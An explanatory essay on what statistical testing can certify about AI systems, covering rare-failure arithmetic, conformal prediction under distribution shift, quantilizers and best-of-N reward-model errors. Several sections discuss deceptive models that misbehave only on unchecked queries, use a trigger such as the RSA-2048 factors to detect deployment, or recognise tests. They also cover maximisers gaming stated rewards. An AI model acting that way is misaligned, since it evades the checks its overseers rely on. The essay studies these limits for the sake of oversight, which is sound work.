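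They tested the method with Qwen3-8B on rankings of six responses, using 3,000 prompts for the pilot and 1,500 for calibration. The trained model predicted 66.6% of pairwise preferences correctly, compared with 66.5% for ordinary DPO. Its conformal sets of possible rankings were on average 2.8% smaller than those built from the DPO model. Both gains are small and concern predictions about responses already in the dataset.

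Liu and colleagues also bound how far the trained model's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The bound requires a correct preference model and bounded rewards. It gets weaker if the comparisons reveal little about the responses the trained model will write.

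## Can random checks rule out rare, costly errors?

If an assistant only ever receives queries from the distribution on which its manager tested it, the bound from its held-out test is valid. But the bound limits how often the assistant makes mistakes, not how much they cost. A company that can tolerate an assistant being wrong about 5% of stationery orders could still be ruined by a single advance payment to a fraudulent vendor.

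Suppose one predictor is wrong on 1% of requests, at a cost of $100 per mistake, so its mistakes cost $1 per request on average. Another is wrong on one request in a million, at a cost of $10 million per mistake, which averages $10 per request. In 300 random checks, the first makes three mistakes on average, while the second has a 99.97% chance of making none. The second will therefore usually look better, even though its mistakes cost ten times as much on average. Weighting mistakes by their cost doesn't help if the sample contains none of the expensive ones.

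### The arithmetic of rare failures

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave an example in the comments on Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020), a proposal for training models to predict human judgments. Suppose people check a predictor on N questions and then use it on 10N more from the same pool. The predictor can't tell checks from use, but it gives a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N). The chance that it passes every check is

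(1 − 1/(10N))^N ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%,

and the chance that it fails at least once in use is

1 − (1 − 1/(10N))^(10N) ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%.

With 300 checks, this predictor's failure rate is one in 3,000. If it passes every check, we can correctly certify that the rate is at most 1%, but a 1% rate would allow 30 failures over the next 3,000 requests. The calculation is the same whether the predictor fails on purpose or because of a bug.

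The zero-error bound requires about three million checks without a mistake to certify a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence. At one check a minute, the manager would need about 25 years of full-time work. A single mistake would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million checks. Engineers have long faced this problem, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on how many trials it takes to demonstrate very small failure probabilities.

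Ruling out even one failure is harder still. To be 95% confident that the chance of even one failure in use is at most 5%, the manager needs about 58 clean checks per request, or about 175,000 checks for 3,000 requests. Deciding the 3,000 requests herself would be less work. If exactly one of the 10,000 requests in her file would lead to disaster, she has to check 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

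*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test with no failures should shift anyone's beliefs. Suppose a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark. This result is about 14 times more likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times more likely at 0.05% than at 0.1%, so it is weak evidence for the lower of those two rates. For a clean result to be ten times more likely at a failure rate of one in two million than at one in a million, the test would need about 4.6 million prompts. Kaur audited eight test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

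### Learning the prior

Christiano's proposal concerns old questions with known answers and new questions that may differ from them. Suppose the company has records of 100,000 past orders, showing which vendors delivered on time, and wants forecasts for next year's orders. The usual approach is to train a neural network on the old orders and apply it to the new ones. Many networks would fit the old data, and the choice between them depends on technical details, such as which one the training algorithm reaches most easily. Christiano regards these details as an implicit prior, which may be nothing like the beliefs of a person who had studied the same records.

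If the records were short, the manager could read them and forecast a random sample of next year's orders, and a network could learn to imitate her forecasts for the rest. Since she can't read 100,000 records, Christiano proposes giving her a few pages of background assumptions, called Z, instead.

1. A model searches for the Z that maximises log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), where the sum covers the old questions. Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds Z. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who accepted Z would give to the true answer y to question x. A network that imitates the person estimates most of these probabilities.
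2. The person takes the best Z as given and forecasts a random sample of the new questions.
3. A second model learns to imitate these forecasts and answers the remaining questions.

For example, one Z might be that late deliveries come from small vendors, and another that they come from vendors whose names begin with a vowel. The manager gives the first a prior probability of 20% and the second one in a million. Suppose someone who accepted the first would give each actual outcome a probability of 70%, and someone who accepted the second would give each 75%. After 100 orders, the second fits the data about 1,000 times better, which doesn't make up for a prior 200,000 times lower. After 200 orders, it fits about 980,000 times better, which outweighs the lower prior.

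Christiano holds that the generalisation from old questions to new ones now comes from the beliefs of a person who has accepted Z. The network only has to generalise from a random sample of the new questions to the rest of them. One commenter objected that the imitating network would still have a strange prior. Christiano replied that neural networks are fine when developers can draw as many random samples as they like from the questions that matter. Another commenter pointed out that two networks with different designs would still disagree on some questions. A held-out test can put an upper limit on how many, because if each network mispredicts the person on at most 1% of questions, the two give different answers on at most 2%.

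Kokotajlo offered his example in reply to Christiano's answer. Christiano conceded that "you still only get a bound on average quality" and that developers need some other way to handle failures too rare to appear in training. He suggested a generalised form of adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model fail. Predictors that abstain when unsure are another option. Christiano maintained that the proposal was still progress, since without it developers wouldn't know which answers to the new questions were good. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, agreed with Kokotajlo. He wrote that sampling from the questions in use helps a lot, but that with finite data a deceptive model can still misbehave some of the time.

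The proposal also has practical problems. Christiano noted that finding a good Z might be much harder than training a network directly, and later added that a competitive Z might have to look a lot like a neural network's weights. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, a later explanation of the idea, calls it more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

### Checking at random during use

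In a separate reply to Christiano, Hubinger argued that the data a model is trained on and the data it sees in use can never have quite the same distribution, because a deceptive model might treat the two differently. He thought the proposal's main advantage was that people can check any answer by asking what a person with access to Z would say. If they randomly choose which answers to check while the model is in use, those answers are a representative sample of its behaviour, even if the training data were different from the data it sees in use.

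Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how this differed from an ordinary held-out test and argued that it could fail for the same reasons. A model that can predict the random number generator can misbehave only on the answers that people won't check. A model might also work out how much time has passed. In Shah's example, a model could answer honestly until it saw the factors of RSA-2048, a very large published number that nobody had factored, and then take them as a sign that its training was over. Hubinger accepted that predictable checks are useless, but he thought true randomness would be fairly easy to get. He replied that a model has much less freedom to misbehave when people keep checking its answers than when they trust it without checking.

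They mostly agreed in the end. Shah described the procedure as randomly choosing which of the questions in use to check and which to trust, then applying the standard theorem, which is valid whatever the training data were. Both accepted that the bound is valid if the checks are drawn from the same distribution as the questions in use, and that drawing the training data from the same distribution as the checks helps the model perform well. Neither claimed more than an average-case guarantee.

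They still disagreed about whether the idea needed a new name. Shah also questioned Hubinger's suggestion that people could accept a convincing justification from the model instead of working out the answer themselves, because this assumes that whatever convinces people is true. Hubinger shared the concern but noted that other alignment proposals rely on similar assumptions.

For some questions, an algorithm could check every answer. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* proposes models that prove to a verification algorithm that each answer is correct. The algorithm should reject every wrong answer, whatever the input. An assistant could prove that an invoice adds up, but there is no comparable algorithm for verifying that the manager would approve it.

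Random checks during use are good at catching persistent failures. Suppose the manager checks 3% of the assistant's decisions, and on 1 July the assistant starts getting everything wrong. A test in June would have revealed nothing, but her checks have a 95% chance of finding a mistake within 99 decisions. If the assistant instead makes a single ruinous payment, she has only a 3% chance of checking it.

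### Can models recognise a test?

If checks look different from real requests, for instance because they lack an order number, an assistant could pass all of them and still fail constantly in use. Even three million passed checks would then be poor evidence of how it handles real requests.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were tests. Each model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked, the results don't show how often they notice a test unprompted or change their behaviour. The real conversations came from public sources and may not resemble any company's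 actual traffic.

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI report that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned the possibility of a test too often for the results to be reliable.

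Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives a minimum error for estimating a model's failure rate from test queries. Suppose one model is safe and another misbehaves whenever it sees a certain cue, which appears in one test query in 10,000 but in 10% of real ones. A random test of 300 queries has a 97% chance of containing no cue, in which case both models give the same answers. Their failure rates in use are 0 and 10%, and Srivastava's theorem implies that any estimate based on the test is off by at least 2.4 percentage points on average for one of the two models.

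Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an older OpenAI model and had a newer model write the next reply. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of those from ordinary tests. The method's forecasts of misbehaviour rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but one forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2.

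Realistic queries don't remove the need for a large sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and that a million samples are unlikely to include a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. The chance of missing such a failure is about 90%, as in Kokotajlo's example, because in both cases the number of checks is a tenth of the number that would produce one failure on average.

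### Estimating failures too rare to see

Developers can estimate rarer failures from smaller samples if they make assumptions about how the AI system fails. *Multilevel splitting*, for example, breaks a failure into steps. Suppose the assistant can make a ruinous payment only if it accepts a false invoice, then misses a warning, then exceeds its spending limit. If each step has at most a 1% chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, the whole sequence has at most a one-in-a-million chance. Certifying all three 1% bounds together with 95% confidence takes 408 trials per step, or 1,224 in total, in which the step being tested never occurs. This works only if every ruinous payment follows this path and the trials of each later step start from a representative sample of situations in which the earlier steps have happened.

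Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a test. A language model's output is partly random, so even a query that gets a safe answer has some *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model answers it harmfully on a given attempt. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

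−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c),

where C and c are positive constants. They estimate these constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, under the assumption that transformed elicitation probabilities have a particular kind of tail, called a Gumbel tail.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000. In this example, multiplying n by ten reduces −log Q by a quarter. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability above about 1 in 180, and one in 100,000 has a probability above about 1 in 50. A developer could therefore predict that a deployment with 100,000 queries will include some that fail often, without seeing any such query first.

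When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Their forecasts of this kind underestimated the risk 34% of the time. They concede that the forecasts are sensitive to the choice of test queries because they rely on ten data points, and that they did not study changes in the query distribution. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests.

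The method needs an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring it takes many samples when failures are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed by drawing them from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weighting each harmful output by how likely the original model is to produce it, relative to the unsafe one. Suppose the original produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten. In 500 attempts, the original would probably produce none, while the unsafe version would produce about 50. If those 50 have an average weight of 1/1,000, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 1 in 10,000, which is correct.

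These estimates matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also showed that a query's wording can matter greatly. One request for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated chance of about one in a million of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, but a reworded version had a 19% chance. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of which outputs are harmful. It can also miss failures that the unsafe version rarely produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the weights given to such outputs can become so large that the estimate becomes unreliable. If the sample from the unsafe version happened to contain none of the outputs that make up half of the original model's failures, the estimate would be about half the true rate, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

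Jones and colleagues' tail assumption is about the AI system and doesn't restrict the manager's beliefs, but the system may violate it. Kokotajlo's predictor has the same small probability of giving a catastrophic answer on each query. A developer who knew which output to look for could find that probability from the predictor's output probabilities. But suppose the predictor instead always fails on one particular query out of 10N and never on the rest. A sample of N queries would probably miss that query, and the other queries' elicitation probabilities wouldn't reveal that it exists.

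## What do the guarantees say about actions outside the sampled distribution?

Once the assistant starts placing orders, its policy may lead to kinds of requests that aren't in last year's file. Suppose nobody at the company bought second-hand machinery last year. Two managers could then agree about every request in the file and disagree about every second-hand machine. Both managers would give the same answers on any sample from the file, so the assistant would build the same predictor and issue the same certificate for both.

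As with the ambiguous question about acceptable purchases, every guess about a machine is wrong for one of the two managers, so the predictor's error rate on machines is at least 50% for at least one of them. Any certificate of a lower rate on machines is therefore false for at least one manager. If the assistant's method may issue false certificates at most 5% of the time for each manager, it can issue such certificates at most 10% of the time. An assistant that guesses by tossing a coin has an error rate of 50% for both managers without asking anything, and more questions from the file can't guarantee a lower rate for both. To do better, the assistant needs questions about machines, or an assumption that links machines to other purchases.

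Requests that are in the file but rare cause a similar problem. Suppose ten of the 10,000 requests, or 0.1%, are for second-hand machines. A sample of 300 misses all ten about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). If the test then finds no mistakes, the assistant can certify an error rate of at most 1%, and this is true even if the predictor is wrong about all ten machines. But if the assistant places half its orders for second-hand machines because they look like bargains, the error rate among its orders could be 50%.

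### Limiting how far a policy can move

In that example, the new policy made requests for second-hand machines 500 times more likely than they were in the file. This number is a *density ratio*, which is how many times more likely a query or action is under a new distribution than under the sampled one. Limiting the density ratio also limits the damage from the change in distribution.

Let D(x) be the probability of request x under the query distribution, P(x) its probability under the new policy, and L(x) the loss from the predictor's guess about it, which can't be negative. If P(x) is at most βD(x) for every request, then

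Σ P(x)L(x) ≤ β Σ D(x)L(x).

The expected loss therefore grows by at most a factor of β. (This β is unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann formula.) If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the same limit applies to the error rate. For example, a policy that picks evenly from 2,000 of the 10,000 requests has β = 5. If the predictor is wrong on at most 1% of the file, it is wrong on at most 5% of the requests this policy picks. The limit can't be improved without further information, because the 2,000 requests might include all of the predictor's mistakes.

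The assistant can even choose the policy after seeing the held-out answers. The test establishes with 95% confidence that the predictor is wrong on at most 100 requests in the file. If so, any 2,000 requests from the file contain at most 100 mistakes, however the assistant picked them. The assistant needs no union bound over policies, because the only random step is the original test. But the predictor must stay fixed, as in any held-out test.

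The argument also assumes that the manager would answer a given request the same way under the new policy, but she might approve one photocopier and refuse the tenth.

### When some requests are entirely new

If even one order in a thousand is of a kind missing from the file, the density ratio is infinite and the limit is useless. *Total variation distance* handles this case better. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If 10% of next year's requests are of a new kind and the rest follow the same distribution as the file, the distance is 10 percentage points.

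A conformal set that covers the manager's rating with probability 1 − α on the old requests covers it on new ones with probability at least

1 − α − (total variation distance).

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a short proof that coverage can't change by more than the total variation distance between the sampled distribution and the new one. Once the assistant has calibrated its sets, "the set contains her rating" is an event, and no event's probability differs between the two distributions by more than that distance. In the example, coverage can fall from 90% to 80% at worst.

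Total variation is a poor measure for a policy that only picks among old requests. If the policy picks evenly from half the file, its total variation distance is 50 percentage points, which lowers a 90% coverage guarantee to 40%. The density ratio gives a guarantee of 80% for the same policy, because the ratio is 2 and the miss rate can at most double, from 10% to 20%.

A more general bound covers both kinds of change. If p is the predictor's error rate on the sampled distribution, its error rate under the new policy is at most

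βp + Σ max(0, P(x) − βD(x))

for any β. The second term is the probability that the policy places on requests beyond β times their old share. Suppose the assistant spreads 95% of its orders evenly over half the file and spends the other 5% on new kinds of purchase. With p = 1% and β = 1.9, the bound is 1.9% + 5% = 6.9%. Setting β = 1 gives the total-variation bound, which is 51%.

An assistant that knows the file and its own policy can calculate these quantities. Measuring how far the vendors' offers have drifted since last year is much harder. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls estimating total variation impractical without the two distributions' densities. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* bounds the lost coverage by a weighted sum of total-variation terms, so an assistant that expects drift can give older answers less weight.

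Total variation can also exaggerate how much a shift affects coverage. Suppose a change in price formats makes every conformal score one cent larger, so that no exact score from last year occurs this year. The total variation distance between the two years' scores is 100%, but coverage barely changes because it depends only on how many scores fall below the threshold. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, the largest difference in the share of scores below any cutoff, would be small if each exact score was rare. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) proves coverage bounds based on this distance. In one of its examples, these bounds justify a set with 90% coverage in large samples, although the total-variation bound guarantees nothing.

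### Choosing the best creates the shift

The assistant may cause a large shift by acting on its predictions. Suppose it searches a catalogue of 10,000 special offers, of which the manager wants 100. Its predictor approves those 100 and another 100 that she doesn't want. The error rate over the catalogue is 1%, but half of the offers the assistant buys are unwanted. Approved offers are 2% of the catalogue, so buying only those gives a density ratio of β = 50, and multiplying this by the 1% error rate also gives 50%.

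Conformal prediction has the same weakness, since its misses can concentrate among the sets that contain only one answer. In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) use conformal sets to decide when a language model has made enough attempts at a training problem, and note that their guarantee doesn't limit how often the answer is wrong when the system stops. The assistant can avoid this weakness by drawing its held-out queries from the offers that its predictor approves.

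The problem gets worse when the assistant buys only the offers with the highest scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned score as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature that people happened to reward in the training data. It gives an example in which training a model on the score lowers the rate at which people accept its outputs, even though the score looked predictive.

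In a similar example with purchases, suppose an offer's score is the average of the chance that the manager approves it and the quality of its brochure.

| Type of offer | Share of catalogue | Chance she approves | Brochure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.5% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Bad | 49.5% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Glossy | 1% | 45% | 1.0 | 0.725 |

The score separates good offers from bad ones almost perfectly, and she would approve about 50% of randomly chosen offers. But an assistant that always buys the highest-scoring offer buys only glossy ones, and she approves 45% of those.

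A common way to choose the best response is *best-of-N sampling*. A language model writes N responses, a *reward model* (a predictor of how good people will find a response) scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system can return a particular response only if it is among the N drafts. By the union bound, the chance of this is at most N times the response's chance of appearing in a single draft. The density ratio is therefore at most N, so the expected loss can grow by a factor of at most N. The ratio can get close to N for rare responses with very high scores.

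Raising N can help as well as hurt. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-N as a competition between the highest scores of correct responses and those of incorrect ones. Suppose half of all responses are correct, and their scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of incorrect responses are also normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Then 62% of the responses that score above 1 are correct, but only 6% of those that score above 4 are. Raising N helps at first and then hurts, because the highest scores mostly belong to incorrect responses. If the incorrect scores had the smaller spread, raising N would keep helping.

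### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits the density ratio directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 as an alternative to agents that always choose the action with the highest expected utility. It takes a base distribution of actions, such as the orders an experienced clerk might place, and ranks the actions by estimated utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the actions' base probabilities.

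A q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to take any action as the base distribution is, so its expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected cost is at most 10 times the base distribution's for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. If the clerk places a ruinous order once in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. A maximiser would place that order every time if it ranked highest.

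The limit applies to every nonnegative cost, including costs that the manager has never mentioned. Among policies that obey the limit for all such costs, a quantilizer has the highest estimated utility. If a policy gave some action more than 1/q times its base probability, a cost that fell entirely on that action would break the limit. A quantilizer therefore does as well as possible by giving the top-ranked actions 1/q times their base probability until the probabilities sum to 1.

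The guarantee requires the random choice. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a policy's losses can be unlimited if it ever takes an action that the base distribution never takes. Carey points out that this affects many methods that maximise a reward plus a bonus for imitating people. With a continuum of actions, each exact action has a base probability of zero, so a method that always picks the single best one has no guarantee.

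A held-out test can bound the clerk's error rate. If 300 randomly drawn orders from the clerk contain no mistakes, that rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence, so a 0.2-quantilizer's error rate is at most 5%. Showing with the same confidence that a 0.01-quantilizer's error rate is at most 1% would take about 30,000 of the clerk's orders without a mistake.

### Is a safe quantilizer useful?

An obvious objection is that a quantilizer with a safe value of q may be barely better than the clerk. Suppose the clerk's orders appear to save the company anywhere from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and also do hidden damage averaging $2 per order. The top fraction q saves 100 − 50q dollars on average, and its hidden damage is at most 2/q dollars. The guaranteed net saving is therefore

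100 − 50q − 2/q.

This is $48 for copying the clerk (q = 1) and reaches a maximum of $80 at q = 0.2. At q = 0.01, it is −$100.50. If the clerk's hidden damage averaged $50 or more, no quantilizer would have a better guarantee than the clerk. A quantilizer is most useful when much better actions are fairly common in the base distribution. A 0.2-quantilizer will almost never choose a deal that the clerk would find once in a million orders, even if it is the best one available.

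An accurate imitation of the clerk may also give the quantilizer little to choose from. If the clerk would use the same vendor 99% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer still uses that vendor at least 90% of the time. In reply to worries about limited benefits, MIRI reports Taylor's suggestion that designers could require low impact only in a restricted domain. The quantilizer might then gain much of the benefit of maximising without a proportional rise in harm.

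The base distribution may itself include costly actions. Suppose one in 100 of the clerk's orders loses the company $100,000 through consequences nobody foresaw, and another one in 100 gains it the same amount. The gains and losses cancel out on average, but the losses alone average $1,000 per order. A 0.01-quantilizer could lose $100,000 on every order if its ranking happened to favour the harmful ones. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have extreme consequences.

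Carey makes this limitation exact. Let k be the clerk's average hidden loss after subtracting hidden benefits, and let c be the largest hidden benefit an order can have. The quantilizer's expected hidden loss is then at most

k/q + c(1 − q)/q.

With q = 0.1 and k = $2, this is $20 if there are no hidden benefits, but $920 if an order can have a hidden benefit of up to $100. If hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

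Repeated decisions are another weakness. Suppose the company will go bankrupt if the assistant chooses the more expensive of two options on all 20 orders in a month. A clerk who chooses at random would do this about once in a million months. A 0.5-quantilizer that ranks the more expensive option higher does it every month, although it only doubles the probability of choosing that option on each order. If the cost of each order doesn't depend on the others, the factor of 1/q still applies to the total. Otherwise, the assistant can quantilize over plans for the whole month, which restores the 1/q limit but leaves less room to improve each order.

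Critics of agents that settle for "good enough" results have also worried that such an agent might build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would avoid this if the base distribution made handing over its decisions unlikely enough. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it is useful to be able to trust a class of actions without trusting any single action in it. But it warns that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. It adds that lowering q may seem to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

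Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the real goal. The base distributions came from recordings of people playing.

- In a task where a car must climb a hill, the stated reward was how far right the car was. The maximiser parked on the right-hand hill instead of reaching the finish.
- In a task where a one-legged robot must hop forward, the stated reward was how far it leaned. The maximiser leaned over and fell.
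- In video pinball, the stated reward was the game's score. The maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want.

The quantilizers achieved more of the real goal than the maximiser in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only task where hidden benefits were impossible and the theory therefore offered a guarantee. Carey notes that the programs only approximated true quantilizers, because they learned from a limited number of recordings.

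### How best-of-N fails

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how much best-of-N can lose because of errors in the reward model. The *reference policy* is the language model that writes the drafts. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on those drafts, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. The *regret* is some better policy's expected true reward minus that of the chosen response. Let C be the ratio of the better policy's probability of writing a response to the reference policy's, averaged over the better policy's responses. A large C means that the reference policy rarely writes the responses that the better policy favours.

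Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most

C/N + ε√N.

The first term falls as N grows because a larger batch of drafts is more likely to contain a good one. The second term rises because the system has more chances to find a draft that the reward model overrates. It grows with √N instead of N because ε² is an average of squared errors, which limits large errors more tightly than small ones.

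Huang and colleagues construct a case with only three possible responses to show that the second term is real. With N = 100, C = 10 and ε = 0.1, this case could describe an assistant that drafts orders.

| Order | Share of drafts | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 0.78 |
| Harmful | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is exactly right on 89.5% of drafts, but it gives harmful orders the highest score. Best-of-N therefore chooses a harmful order whenever one appears.

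| Number of drafts | Chooses a good order | Chooses a harmful order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 62% | 5% |
| 30 | 82% | 14% |
| 100 | 61% | 39% |
| 500 | 8% | 92% |

The lower bound implies that for every N there is some reward model for which best-of-N does this badly, but not that every reward model has such a flaw.

Even with the best choice of N, the regret can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the theoretical minimum for any method is proportional to ε. At ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring other factors. The proof uses an infinite list of responses, each a quarter as likely as the one before under the reference policy but half as likely under the better policy, at least for the early part of the list. A small N misses the good responses further down the list, but increasing N makes the selection more vulnerable to the reward model's errors.

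Best-of-N comes close to the minimum if the better policy's maximum density ratio is about the same as its average. This happens when every answer is either right or wrong and the better policy picks evenly among the right ones.

### Separating the number of drafts from the risk

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which chooses response y with probability

(reference probability of y) × max(0, (score of y − λ)/b).

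The parameter b sets the level of caution, and the algorithm calculates λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio rises in proportion to how far the score exceeds λ, but b limits how high it can go. Extra drafts only help the algorithm approximate this formula, so they don't push it further towards overrated responses. With the right value of b, the algorithm's regret is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum. In the three-order example, the algorithm with the recommended setting chooses a good order 92% of the time and a harmful one 8% of the time. Finding that setting requires knowing C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

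In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the small language model Phi-3-Mini wrote answers to school mathematics problems, and each method could use up to 8,192 drafts per problem. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the language model alone, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks and reward models were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because each answer was either right or wrong, a case in which best-of-N is already close to optimal.

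The method guards against the worst reward model consistent with ε. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that real reward models may not be flawed in the worst possible way, and proposes a form of pessimism that adapts to this.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute how much the weakness of best-of-N matters in practice. (Block worked on both papers.) They argue that developers usually observe only which of two responses people prefer. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by *win rate*, the chance that the chosen response beats a random draft. By this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. It still deteriorates when N is too large, because part of their bound on its regret grows with N times the rate at which the reward model misjudges pairs of drafts.

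Their remedy is to draw N drafts and return one at random from the top N/M. As N grows, this becomes a quantilizer with q = 1/M, and its density ratio stays at or below M however many drafts the system draws. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter called training quantilizers an open problem. This procedure partly addresses that problem, because a system that can sample from the base distribution needs no special training to quantilize, although a q of one in a million would take more than a million drafts per decision.

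With q = 0.1, a quantilizer in the three-order example chooses a good order 95% of the time and a harmful one 5% of the time. With q = 0.01, it chooses each 50% of the time. The developer therefore still has to decide how far the policy may move from the sampled distribution, and calibrating that limit from data requires further assumptions.

Win rate is a reasonable measure for chatbot replies, but it ignores how bad a loss is. A ruinous order and a slightly disappointing one each count as one lost comparison. Sriraman and Block explain that best-of-N does well on win rate because rare responses with extreme rewards hardly affect it. For a manager who mainly worries about one ruinous payment, expected loss is the better measure, and Huang and colleagues' warning about large N still applies.

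## Which assumptions extend a guarantee to new policies and new kinds of question?

To extend a guarantee to purchases that were rare or missing in the file, the assistant might assume that the manager judges each request as she did before, that new kinds of purchase arise the same way as old ones, or that one of its candidate descriptions of her is correct.

### Reweighting answers for a known policy

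Suppose 90% of the requests in the file are for ordinary supplies and 10% are for machinery, and the assistant's new policy picks each kind half the time. The density ratio is then 5 for machinery and 5/9 for ordinary supplies. *Weighted conformal prediction* weights each calibration query by its density ratio when setting the threshold.

With 90 ordinary calibration queries and 10 for machinery, the total weight is 90 × 5/9 + 10 × 5 = 100. If the next query is for machinery, it adds a weight of 5. For 90% coverage, the scores at or below the threshold must have a combined weight of at least 0.9 × 105 = 94.5. The calibration scores above it can then have a combined weight of at most 5.5, which allows one machinery query or nine ordinary ones. The unweighted method would leave the nine highest scores above the threshold regardless of type, and these could belong to nine of the ten machinery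 queries.

The proof adapts the rank argument for ordinary conformal prediction. If we shuffle the new request in with the 100 calibration requests, each of the 101 would be equally likely to be the new one under exchangeability. Here, the chances are proportional to the weights, so each machine request is nine times as likely to be the new one as each ordinary request. The new score is therefore at or below the threshold with probability at least 90%.

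Reweighting makes the sample less informative. By a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², these 100 weighted queries are about as informative as 36 equally weighted ones. If the next request had a weight above 11.1, the 100 calibration scores would carry less than 90% of the total weight, so the set would have to include every rating. When the sample barely represents a request, the method's answer is therefore still valid but uninformative. The method assumes that the assistant knows the density ratios and that the manager would rate a given request the same way under either policy.

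The assistant may also have to choose between actions and see the result of only the one it chooses. Suppose a clerk chose a supplier at random for each of last year's orders, A with probability 80% and B with probability 20%, and the manager rated each delivery. To predict her ratings under a new policy, the assistant can use the orders where the clerk chose the supplier the policy would have chosen. It weights each order by 1 divided by the clerk's probability of choosing that supplier, so orders from A get a weight of 1.25 and orders from B get a weight of 5.

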